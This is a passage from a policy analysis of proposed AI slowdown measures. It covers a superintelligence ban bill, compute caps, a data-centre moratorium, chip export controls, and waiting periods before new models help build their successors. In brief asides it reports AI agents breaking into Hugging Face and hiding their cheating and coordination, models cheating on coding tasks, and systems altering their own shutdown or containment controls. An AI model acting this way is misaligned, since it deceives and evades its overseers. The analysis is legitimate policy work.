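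Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, regardless of how it performs on ordinary tasks. This criterion is closer to what the sponsors fear, but it's hard to see how anyone could test for it safely. A regulator would have to infer this ability from lesser ones, such as hacking or evading shutdown, and experts would probably disagree about how strong that evidence is.

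### A pause that ends in an approval regime

When the pause ended, developers would need a charter from the new department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. The pause is therefore also the first stage of an approval regime, and it isn't obvious whether to classify the Act as a moratorium or an approval regime.

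The argument for classifying a policy by its steady state is that the pause is temporary, while the approval system could last for generations. A short gap is also a normal side effect of setting up a licensing office. If a country required licences for new medicines from January but the office opened in February, hardly anyone would call the gap a moratorium on new medicines.

Legislators can avoid a pause in training by letting companies continue until the rules are ready, but Sanders and Casar chose to stop them first. Suppose two laws create the same department with the same rules, and the department takes 18 months to set up, but only the second law stops developers from training in the meantime. The second law could delay the next frontier model by well over a year more than the first, yet someone who looked only at the rules in force after setup would put both laws in the same category.

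The Act is better classified by period. During the pause, no developer could earn permission to train, however good its safety work, because the prohibition would end only when the government had finished its own task. Frontier developers already train far above 10^25 FLOP, so the limit would constrain them, making the first period an explicit slowdown. The second period is an approval regime, and how much it slowed development would depend on what the department required and how fast it worked.

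The length of the first period is very hard to predict. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the bureau took a year to open, and the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. If the AI department took as long, the pause would last several times longer than the six months in the 2023 letter. It could last longer still if a court read "fully staffed" literally, since large agencies nearly always have vacancies. But much of the Act's effect would depend on officials whom the sponsors don't choose. A president who disliked the pause could end it within months by hiring quickly and having the department issue minimal rules. The secretary might also raise the threshold until few developers were above it.

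### Whether a ban on superintelligence slows anything now

Some bans on things that nobody could yet do have left related research legal. In 2001 Britain outlawed human reproductive cloning, which nobody was known to have achieved, by making it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman. Scientists could still get licences to study cloned embryos in the laboratory, because the forbidden step was separate and easy to recognise.

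AI training has no such separate step. A developer begins a run without knowing exactly what the model will be able to do, so the run might produce a useful product or an illegal one. Recklessness in criminal law usually means knowingly taking a substantial and unjustified risk. If a company's own researchers thought there was a 10 percent chance that the next model would exceed humans at most tasks, its executives would have a strong personal reason to train a smaller one. The ban could then slow development before a superintelligence existed.

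The ban's effect would depend on how close developers thought they were to superintelligence. In 2023 most executives could have dismissed the risk of building one by accident. That would be harder for a company whose president has suggested that its latest product may be AGI. The ban might also deter investors who fund today's models partly in the hope of owning a share of a superintelligence later, though it's hard to say how many do.

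The Act's rules on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" would probably constrain AI developers sooner. Roll Call reports that these characteristics include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Casar also said that the bill bans "AI building AI". Existing models may already have some of these abilities. In a loose sense, any chatbot that can bluff at poker can deceive a human, and Axios reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

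News reports differ on how strict this part is. Roll Call and Scripps News describe a ban on systems with such characteristics, while Stan describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign to watch for. A ban could outlaw most advanced chatbots at once if officials read "deceive" broadly, whereas a requirement that the department monitor for these characteristics would not by itself slow any developer.

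### Critics and replies

Sanders has openly called for a slowdown, telling the Associated Press, "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'" (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The main dispute is whether the United States should slow down alone.

Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Landes describes the worry as losing ground to adversaries without reducing the underlying risk. Casar reportedly replied that voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". That is a good answer to people who want to rely on company promises, but it doesn't address the worry about losing ground to China.

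The sponsors' more relevant reply is that their bill would direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use tools such as export controls. Sanders has urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, and compared this to Ronald Reagan's nuclear arms talks with Mikhail Gorbachev. But the American pause would begin whether or not those talks made progress.

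This objection gets stronger the longer a pause lasts, and the Act sets no maximum. If Chinese developers were eight months behind and kept working at the same speed, a six-month American pause would delay the world's most capable AI by up to six months, and the United States would keep a small lead. A two-year pause would delay it by only about eight months, after which China would lead. These numbers are invented, and Chinese developers might slow down if they had fewer new American models to learn from.

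Trump treats the AI race as a given. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September, as quoted by Roll Call. The next day, Bengio told the UN Security Council that the race "is the product of choices". Both could be right, because Washington and Beijing could choose to stop racing together, but either might lose out by stopping alone.

Another criticism is that a pause would delay useful discoveries. Casar answers that the bill would leave many systems alone, and he expects AI to bring medical breakthroughs. The compute trigger partly supports his answer, since ESM3, a large protein model from 2024, used about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. But if the breakthroughs come from general models that can read papers and plan experiments, the pause would delay them.

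The sponsors also argue that they are only holding companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and claims that none of them has taken meaningful steps to honor them. That claim is overstated, because OpenAI had paused frontier training only weeks earlier. A stronger argument is that OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume.

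Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a campaign group called the Alliance for Secure AI, shares the sponsors' fears and said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but he wants "a more measured approach". The Standard reports that the Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out even mandatory licensing before new models are released, so the administration would presumably reject the Act's steady state as well as its pause.

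### The other "AI moratorium"

In American politics in 2025, "AI moratorium" usually meant a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. House Republicans put a ten-year version into that year's budget bill. Senate rules limit what such a bill can contain, so in June the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the proposal so that states would have to comply with the moratorium to get federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1.

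A House bill of September 2025 revived the idea, proposing a "temporary moratorium" on certain state AI laws, according to Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025). In November, congressional Republicans tried to add a provision overriding state AI laws to the annual defence bill, as LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025) describes, but Congress passed the bill without it.

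These proposals are moratoria in the ordinary sense, since they forbid something for a time. But they restrict state governments, and would have left AI developers with fewer rules to follow. Such a measure might speed up frontier development or make little difference to it, but it would not stop any training run.

Because both policies are called moratoria, a poll or quotation about "the AI moratorium" can mean opposite things depending on which one it refers to. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene opposed the 2025 moratorium because she would not vote for "the development of Skynet", the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Someone who said they were against the AI moratorium in June 2025 probably wanted more control over AI companies, while someone who said the same about the Sanders bill in September 2026 probably wanted less.

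## Caps on computing power, chips and data centres

The 10^25 FLOP trigger in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would act as a compute cap while the Act's pause lasted. Most laws that mention training compute use it only as a threshold for extra duties.

Thresholds and caps need to move in opposite directions as AI advances. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects the 10^26 threshold for extra scrutiny to rise over time, so that it affects only a few of the largest systems. A cap has to fall to keep blocking the same level of ability, because improvements in training methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach it.

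Governments can limit compute at several points:

- A cap on training runs limits the total operations that go into one model.
- A cap on hardware limits how many chips anyone may own or connect.
- A limit on data-centre construction restricts the buildings and power that chips need.
- An export control restricts which chips may go to another country.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes two ways to enforce a limit on training runs. Governments can control who gets large amounts of hardware, or they can regulate the hardware itself so that a large cluster works only with authorisation.

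### Three proposed caps

Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* under which governments would ban the development, possession and use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. Systems above 10^21 FLOP would need safeguards such as audits and protection against theft. GPT-4 used about 21 times the limit, so governments following the text literally would have had to withdraw it. Miotti expected the limits to need lowering as algorithms improved, and the signatories would review them at least once a year. *Taking control* (2023) proposed a route to such a treaty, starting with national caps in the United States and the United Kingdom.

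Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, chose a much higher limit of 10^27 FLOP in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which he revised in 2025. No known model had used that much compute, so his cap would have blocked larger training runs without affecting existing models. He would also limit the speed at which finished models run to 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the combined full speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. This partly addresses the objection that developers can make up for less training compute by using more when models answer.

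Aguirre counts compute more strictly than usual. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. Under his rules, the small model's total would include the compute that went into the large one. Otherwise, a company could use one model just below the cap to train another and report each model's compute separately.

The strictest of these proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if built with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban new training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP and further training of an existing model that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval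 from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Companies could keep running their existing models.

| | Miotti | *Keep the Future Human* | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 10^21, safeguards | 10^25, reporting | 10^22, approval and monitoring |
| Cap on training | 10^24 | 10^27 | 10^24, or 10^23 for further training of existing models |
| Rule on hardware | Governments report large concentrations | Limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on running models | More than 16 H100s' worth only in monitored sites |
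| Who could lift the cap | A new international agency | Governments, by agreement | The agreement's governing bodies |

The MIRI agreement's rule on hardware is not a limit on how many chips a country may own. It limits how many can stay out of sight. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second at their peak. At 40 percent of that speed, they would need about 18 days for a run of 10^22 FLOP and five years for one of 10^24. Nobody would have to inspect what a cluster this small was doing, because it couldn't complete an illegal run in a useful time. (A cheat could connect many small clusters, so the draft also counts chips as one cluster if they have fast enough links or work on a task together.)

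The agreement's cap isn't quite absolute, since its technical body could authorise larger runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles or medical technology. A company that wanted to train a more capable general model couldn't get an exemption by being careful, so for that company the limit is a cap. A maker of medical software would face something closer to an approval regime.

Scher and colleagues defend a limit below the current frontier by pointing to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships. The treaty also limited cruisers to 10,000 tons, and navies responded by building them up to that limit and fitting in as much fighting power as they could. AI developers under a compute cap would have a similar incentive to use all the compute allowed and get as much capability from it as possible.

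### How much a cap would slow AI development

Suppose the largest training run uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as Grok 4 did, and the largest runs grow fivefold every year. A government then introduces a cap of 10^27. Runs can double once more before they reach it, which takes

log 2 / log 5 ≈ 0.43 years

or about five months. Until then the cap is idle.

After five months the largest runs stay at 10^27, but models can still improve, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. "Effective compute" is the amount that today's methods would need to produce an equally good model. If efficiency triples every year, effective compute grows as follows:

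without the cap: 5 × 3 = 15 times a year

at the cap: 1 × 3 = 3 times a year

Comparing these rates on a logarithmic scale makes sense if each tenfold increase in effective compute brings a similar gain in ability, which is roughly how developers have tended to think about it. On that scale, progress continues at about 41 percent of its former rate (log 3 / log 15 ≈ 0.41), so a tenfold increase takes about 25 months instead of 10.

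| Effective compute, relative to the start | Month reached without the cap | Month reached with it | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10.2 | 17.6 | 7.4 |
| 100 times | 20.4 | 42.7 | 22.3 |
| 1,000 times | 30.6 | 67.9 | 37.3 |

The delay grows for as long as the cap stays in place. A short moratorium can lose much of its effect if developers catch up afterwards, but they cannot catch up on scale while a cap is in force.

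These numbers hold only if every country with a leading developer obeys the cap, the law counts all stages of training, and the largest runs would otherwise have kept growing fivefold. The last assumption is doubtful over many years, because a company might run out of money or electricity. In that case, the numbers would overstate the cap's effect, since growth would have slowed anyway.

The rate of efficiency gains matters even more. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At a factor of 60, effective compute would grow 300-fold a year without the cap and 60-fold with it. Progress would continue at 72 percent of its former rate, so the same cap would slow it by less than a third instead of more than half. People may disagree about whether compute caps work simply because they estimate the rate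 of efficiency gains differently.

### Whether better methods need more compute

The example also assumes that a cap on training leaves the search for better methods unaffected. Barnett (2025) tested this assumption in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* by cataloguing 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimating the compute needed to develop each one. Half would still have been possible under either a cap at the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, or a limit of eight H100 chips.

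That is fairly strong evidence that a high cap would not stop algorithmic research. GPT-2 used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so Aguirre's cap is about 500,000 times higher than the first limit Barnett tried.

Counting improvements doesn't show how much each one mattered, and the half that needed more compute could have been more valuable. But the most famous improvement, the transformer design behind modern language models, needed little compute to develop. Its inventors trained their largest version on eight chips in three and a half days. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. However, Barnett also found that the compute used for the more demanding improvements doubled every year, so a fixed cap might hinder future ideas more than it would have hindered past ones.

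If the cap reduced efficiency gains from 3 times to 1.5 times a year, effective compute would grow at about 15 percent of its former rate. But a company that can't put all its chips into one enormous training run could use them for thousands of experiments below the limit. If this raised efficiency gains to 5 times a year, effective compute would grow at about 59 percent of its former rate. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. A cap on hardware would make faster efficiency gains less likely, because experiments also need chips.

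Scher and colleagues conclude that an agreement must restrict research as well, though they call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea". They worry that if the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling by a factor of three each year, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. They hope to limit the restrictions to work that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also argues that hardware controls alone probably could not stop progress, but notes that monitoring or shaping algorithmic research faces large political and practical obstacles.

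The research restriction could slow development more than the compute cap does. It is also much harder to define, since the same paper might help a hospital run a small model cheaply and a company train a large one.

### The same cap at different frontiers

A cap's effect depends on how large training runs already are when it takes effect. The table shows what happens if the 10^27 cap is imposed at different times, again assuming fivefold growth in the size of runs and threefold gains in efficiency.

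| Largest run when the cap begins | Effect |
|---|---|
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | Idle for about 29 months |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | Idle for about 5 months, then slows progress |
| 10^28 | Stops larger runs at once, and new models need about 25 months of efficiency gains to match the best old one |

Aguirre's cap might already belong near the bottom of the table, but outsiders can't tell whether adopting it now would change anything. If the largest runs had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4 appeared in July 2025, they would have passed 4 × 10^27 by November 2026. The cap, which Aguirre set above every known model, would then force developers to cut their largest runs by three-quarters. If companies have put their extra chips into reinforcement learning and answering users, the largest run may still be below the cap.

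The two caps of 10^24 FLOP are far below any plausible frontier, at one five-hundredth of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4. If efficiency triples each year, developers under these caps would need nearly six years before they could train a model from scratch that equalled one trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP today. At the highest estimate, a 60-fold gain each year, they would need about 18 months.

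Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that a limit on training compute won't pause AI development, even if the limit is below what developers commonly use, because data and algorithms keep improving. The models developers may still train would indeed get better, but it might be years before one surpassed the best models trained before the limit, and most people would call that a halt at the frontier. The main exception is that developers could train those older models further, which is presumably one reason the MIRI agreement limits such training separately.

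A cap that has no effect at first can become severe without any change in its wording, so the rules for adjusting it are as important as the starting number. Finke notes that raising a limit far enough is the same as abolishing it. A fixed expiry date would be easy to verify, but developers who expected the limit to end could use the time to prepare for a burst of larger training runs. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and found that none sets specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. He recommends a fixed first period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for safe development, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. He suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long.

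That organisation would have a lot of power over the pace of AI. If it lowered the cap in line with efficiency gains, by two-thirds a year in the worked example, effective compute and ability would stop growing. If it raised the cap fivefold a year, runs would grow as fast as they had before. A forecaster who knows only that a treaty "caps compute" therefore knows very little about how much it will slow development.

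### The data-centre moratorium bill

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which U.S. Senator Sanders introduced in March 2026, would limit hardware by stopping data centre construction. The bill covers any facility that companies use to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers other sites above 20 megawatts if they have liquid cooling or server racks that draw a lot of power. Twenty megawatts could power roughly 14,000 H100 chips, far fewer than developers use for the largest training runs. This second criterion doesn't depend on what the computers are for, so it could include a new supercomputer for weather forecasting.

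Under the bill, no one could start or continue building a covered facility, or upgrade an existing one. The ban on upgrades may matter as much as the ban on construction. The bill counts server racks as part of a data centre, so replacing old racks with faster ones would probably be illegal. If a court allowed replacements, a company could keep adding compute inside existing buildings until it ran out of electrical power.

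The moratorium would last until new laws met several conditions. The federal government would have to review and approve AI products before release. The laws would also have to prevent job losses from AI and share the industry's wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and nearby communities could reject them.

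These conditions go beyond AI safety. Even if Congress set up an excellent safety regime, the moratorium would continue if household electricity bills were still unprotected. A developer couldn't end it by making its models safer or its data centres cleaner. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, so they are better understood as a statement of what the sponsor wants in exchange for lifting it than as binding requirements.

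The bill's purpose is also mixed. Its findings quote the 2023 pause letter, the 2025 superintelligence statement and several warnings about human extinction or mass unemployment, but it would also require the Secretary of Energy to report every quarter on each data centre's water use, noise and wages.

The legal form is clearer. The text singles out AI facilities and sets conditions that no developer can meet by its own efforts. Because it limits the main physical input to frontier development, it can reasonably be treated as a cap on hardware at its existing level. It would become an explicit slowdown once developers needed more compute than they had, probably soon, since they were already building new sites.

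It is harder to estimate how much the moratorium would slow training. Companies also use data centres to answer users' queries, so a company short of chips could protect its next training run by raising prices or limiting free users. Chatbots might then become slower before any frontier model was delayed. Over several years that response would stop working, because the company would lose revenue and its existing chips would fall further behind.

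Companies could also try to build abroad, so the bill would ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium. Hardly any country would qualify, and the United States wouldn't have such laws either when the ban began. The export rule would make the domestic limit much harder to escape, but it would also give other countries a strong reason to develop their own chips.

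### Grid approvals and local votes

A government can delay data centres without setting out to regulate AI. A pause on grid approvals, such as the one in Texas, affects when new sites can get electricity. The usual reason for such a pause is that the grid may not have enough power, and a data centre that stores photos can strain it as much as one that trains AI models. A grid pause is therefore at most a de facto slowdown, whereas a ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP would explicitly limit AI development, even if its purpose were to save electricity.

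If a developer needs a new one-gigawatt site for its next model and has to wait a year for a grid connection, the model could be a year late if nothing else is available. But the developer might install its own gas turbines, rent capacity from a cloud company, or build in another state. The model could then be delayed by only a month, or not at all. The number of gigawatts on hold is therefore poor evidence, by itself, of a slowdown at the frontier.

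Local ballot measures are usually weaker still. Voters who faced questions about data centres in November 2026 could decide what happened in their own area, but not whether a company trained a model somewhere else. Some might reject a site because of its water use while otherwise supporting AI. A single refusal probably just moves the project to another site. If hundreds of communities refused, developers could run short of suitable sites, and the combined effect might exceed that of a national law with a high cap. This would be a de facto slowdown that no single measure caused, which is especially awkward for a forecaster who has to name the policy responsible.

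### Chip export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Shortly before, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the aim was to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. A revision to the rules in 2023 set a threshold of 4,800 for "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed on which the H100 scores 15,824.

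Slowing one country to keep another ahead is different from slowing the frontier. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months. If export controls delayed Chinese developers by a year, the lead would grow to 19 months, but the world's most capable model would still arrive on the same date. It might even arrive sooner, because chips that Chinese companies would have bought could go to American ones. But American developers might be willing to spend longer on safety if they felt less pressure from Chinese competitors.

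The delay to Chinese developers isn't certain either. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* points to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that came close to the frontier despite hardware constraints. This suggests that a shortage of hardware can push researchers towards the efficiency gains that weaken a compute cap. The controls may still have had an effect, since DeepSeek might have done even better with more chips.

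Export controls meet the tests of purpose and legal form if the question is whether Washington has tried to slow Chinese AI. They don't count as a frontier-AI slowdown policy while the leading developers are American and can buy all the chips they want. This answer could change. If a Chinese company led the field, the same rules would hold back the frontier itself. The government can also change its mind about the aim. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip at least as powerful as the H100, to approved customers in China, with the United States taking a share of the revenue. (Export law can also restrict particular models instead of chips, as it did in June 2026.)

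Export rules could support a global slowdown if access to chips depended on how the buyer's government regulated AI. Belfield proposes that countries should be able to import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their regulation of frontier AI. China could then qualify to buy chips by regulating its own developers. In the scenario that Barnett and Scher call a US National Project, by contrast, the US would want to keep its lead whatever safety rules other countries adopted. Belfield wants the certified regulation to cover risk assessments and possibly approval of large training runs, so his scheme could spread an approval regime but would not set a cap. The same mechanism would spread a cap if countries had to limit training compute in order to buy chips.

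## Waiting periods before new models may help build their successors

A compute cap limits how much hardware a developer can use, but not how much of its research it can delegate to AI models. A waiting period would place a narrow limit on that delegation. For a fixed time after training a new model, the developer could not use it to help build more capable ones.

AI already does a lot of the work at leading developers. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its systems. In November METR estimated that perhaps 80 percent of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress came from AI doing AI research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models, progress could keep accelerating. A waiting period is meant to slow this process, which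 is called recursive self-improvement.

### Amodei's proposal

The proposal comes from two essays by Anthropic's chief executive. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. He worried that AI's role in building AI had drastically sped up progress since the summer, and that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling powerful models from the weak ones they had then. Now, he argues, even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

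The second essay outlines a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, lists five principles, one of which is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the other four principles, which would also apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

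- Companies would assess risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government or licensed outside testers would examine models, with power to block releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, as supervisors do in banks.
- Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not improved to match.

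Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of its own. The company says that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says the company may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Like Anthropic's delayed training run, the wait is voluntary and so not a slowdown policy, but it shows how a legal requirement might work.

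### How much a wait could slow development

Suppose each generation of models takes 120 days to build, and all the work depends on the newest model. Nothing then happens during the wait, and progress slows to

building time ÷ (building time + wait)

of its former speed. With a 60-day wait that is 120 ÷ 180, or two thirds. The same wait matters more if developers build models faster.

| Time to build a generation | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
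|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 90% | 67% | 57% |
| 60 days | 81% | 50% | 40% |
| 30 days | 68% | 33% | 25% |

Even if AI cut the time needed to build a model to a single day, a 60-day wait would limit developers to about six generations a year. The same wait would have little effect if each generation took much longer than 60 days to build.

A 60-day wait would not necessarily keep progress at today's pace. If developers now need 120 days to build each generation and AI cuts that to 30, each generation would take 90 days including the wait, so new generations would still arrive a third faster than today. A 90-day wait would keep them arriving as often as they do now.

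These figures overstate the slowdown, because developers can keep working with older models during the wait. Suppose the previous model does research at 80 percent of the new one's speed. In the 60-day wait, it does work that would have taken the new model 48 days, which leaves 72 days of work for the new model. A 120-day generation then takes 132 days, so progress runs at 91 percent of its former speed instead of 67 percent. With a 30-day generation, developers would sometimes have to use a model two generations old. If that reduces their speed by another fifth, long-run progress would be at about 73 percent of its former speed instead of 33 percent.

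Human researchers also keep working during the wait, and training runs can continue. A company could even schedule the next model's pretraining, which can take months, to start during the newest model's waiting period.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a more detailed model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. They explain that the delays are short because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

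The delays are much longer if the waits run strictly one after another. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that there are six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and the abilities he fears. Six 60-day waits would total 360 days, nearly three times Gould and Bostock's figure, and six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

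Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's pacing proposals, in their current form, would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for. Their exact figures depend on one speculative model of AI progress. If each generation were much better than the last, the older model would be a poor substitute and the delay would be longer. But the general point seems right, and it suggests that a waiting period has to be long enough to leave developers with a clearly worse model. The AI Futures Project has suggested a rule that only AIs trained at least nine months earlier could do or assist AI research.

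### Whether a waiting period is a slowdown policy

Judged by its purpose, the waiting period fairly clearly counts as a slowdown policy, since Amodei calls it a speed limit. He opposes a pause and wrote in September that pacing doesn't mean halting model training, but that is consistent with wanting slower progress.

A waiting period is harder to classify by its legal form. It doesn't ban training runs or cap compute, and it need not require approval, since it can end automatically. A developer could start a training run ten times larger than any before it on the first day of the wait, as long as the new model didn't help.

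A company with good safety methods can finish required tests early, but no developer can shorten a 60-day wait by doing better safety work. In that respect the measure is a small moratorium on one method of development, and it restarts with each new model.

It therefore seems best to count a mandatory wait as an explicit slowdown policy, though a weak one, if developers would otherwise have used their new models sooner. Someone who reserves the term for limits on training runs or hardware could reasonably disagree. The wait would add no delay if other rules, such as mandatory tests that took three months, already kept models out of research for at least as long. A legally required 60-day wait might add only 46 days for Anthropic, which already waits 14.

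If the agency could keep extending the wait without limit, a developer would in practice need its consent to use the model for research at all, and the law would work like an approval regime for that use. The measure would still be a waiting period if the agency could extend it only once, by 30 days.

### Telling capability research from safety research

The exemption for safety work is probably the hardest part to enforce. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. A regulator would have to make that decision for companies that want to use their best model as soon as possible.

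Much useful work improves both alignment and capability. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is strengthening its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data to improve alignment. Suppose a new model spends its waiting period rewriting programming tasks on which earlier models learned to cheat. Training on the new tasks may make its successor more honest, but will probably also make it a better programmer, because it now has to solve them.

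Companies could describe almost any improvement as safety work if the regulator judged projects by their stated aims. Judging them by their results instead might lead the regulator to forbid some of the best safety research, because that research is also useful in other ways.

A narrower exemption would be easier to enforce. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a forum post published three weeks before Amodei's second essay, proposed that companies could use a new model internally only for safety testing until a waiting period ended. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Testing a model is much easier to distinguish from building its successor than "safety research" is. However, the company's best model couldn't do other safety work in the meantime. That could be a real loss, since Anthropic says its own models did much of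 the work of finding more than 18,000 security issues in its systems.

Another option would be to let the new model do safety research but keep the results out of its successors' training until the waiting period ended. An inspector could check the records of what went into a training run more easily than researchers' motives. Staff would still remember what they had learned from the model, so the separation wouldn't be perfect.

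Regulators would also need a clear start date for the waiting period. A model can be useful before its training ends, so a developer might do research with a partly trained version. Under annawang's proposal, the developer would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the exact version, and the wait for that version would start then. The developer could continue training the model during the wait. annawang worries that blocking training as well would discourage developers from submitting versions for testing.

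The definition of "significantly more capable" could also leave a loophole. Suppose the threshold is a gain of ten points on some test, and a company trains a series of models that each score four points more than the last. If the regulator compares each model with its predecessor, none of them has to wait. Annawang would instead compare each model with the last one that completed a wait, so the third model would have to wait because it scores 12 points more than that one.

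Amodei relies mainly on embedded evaluators for enforcement, and his September essay treats them as the key to verifying any promise about pace. They could read records of what a company had asked the new model to do. But Mowshowitz finds that companies are not yet giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

### Bans on AI that builds AI

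Some members of Congress want a ban instead. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that "we need to stop, ban self-improving AI" (The Tribune, *It doesn't go nearly far enough*, 2026). Later that month he announced plans for a Human Control Over AI Act. Stan had not seen the bill, but reports in *Civilizational extinction risk* (2026) that it would ban models that recursively self-improve, or that change their own objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity.

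This is a moratorium followed by an approval regime, as in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Representative Casar says also bans "AI building AI". A new model could join the research after two or three months under Amodei's waiting period, unless the agency extended it, but might never join under Khanna's ban.

How much such a ban would slow AI depends on what counts as self-improvement. Parekh describes three stages. In the first, humans design the experiments and write the code with some help from AI. In the second, which he thinks the industry has reached, AI does most of that work under human supervision. In the third, AI designs, trains and tests its successor with no human involved. Banning only the third stage would have no effect today, since Amodei says no AI can yet do this. A ban that also covered the second would outlaw the way leading companies already work, and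 could slow them far more than a 60-day wait.

A narrow ban would also be easy to evade if it required only that a human take part, because a company could have an employee press "approve" at each step without understanding the work. Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised", so he and Khanna agree about the last stage but disagree about how far companies should be able to go towards it.

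### Objections and replies

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, thinks Amodei's plan would let the industry get dangerously close to that line and would not stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams (2026). The arithmetic partly supports him, because progress could still be faster than today with a 60-day wait, even if no older model helps with the work in the meantime. Häggström compares Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

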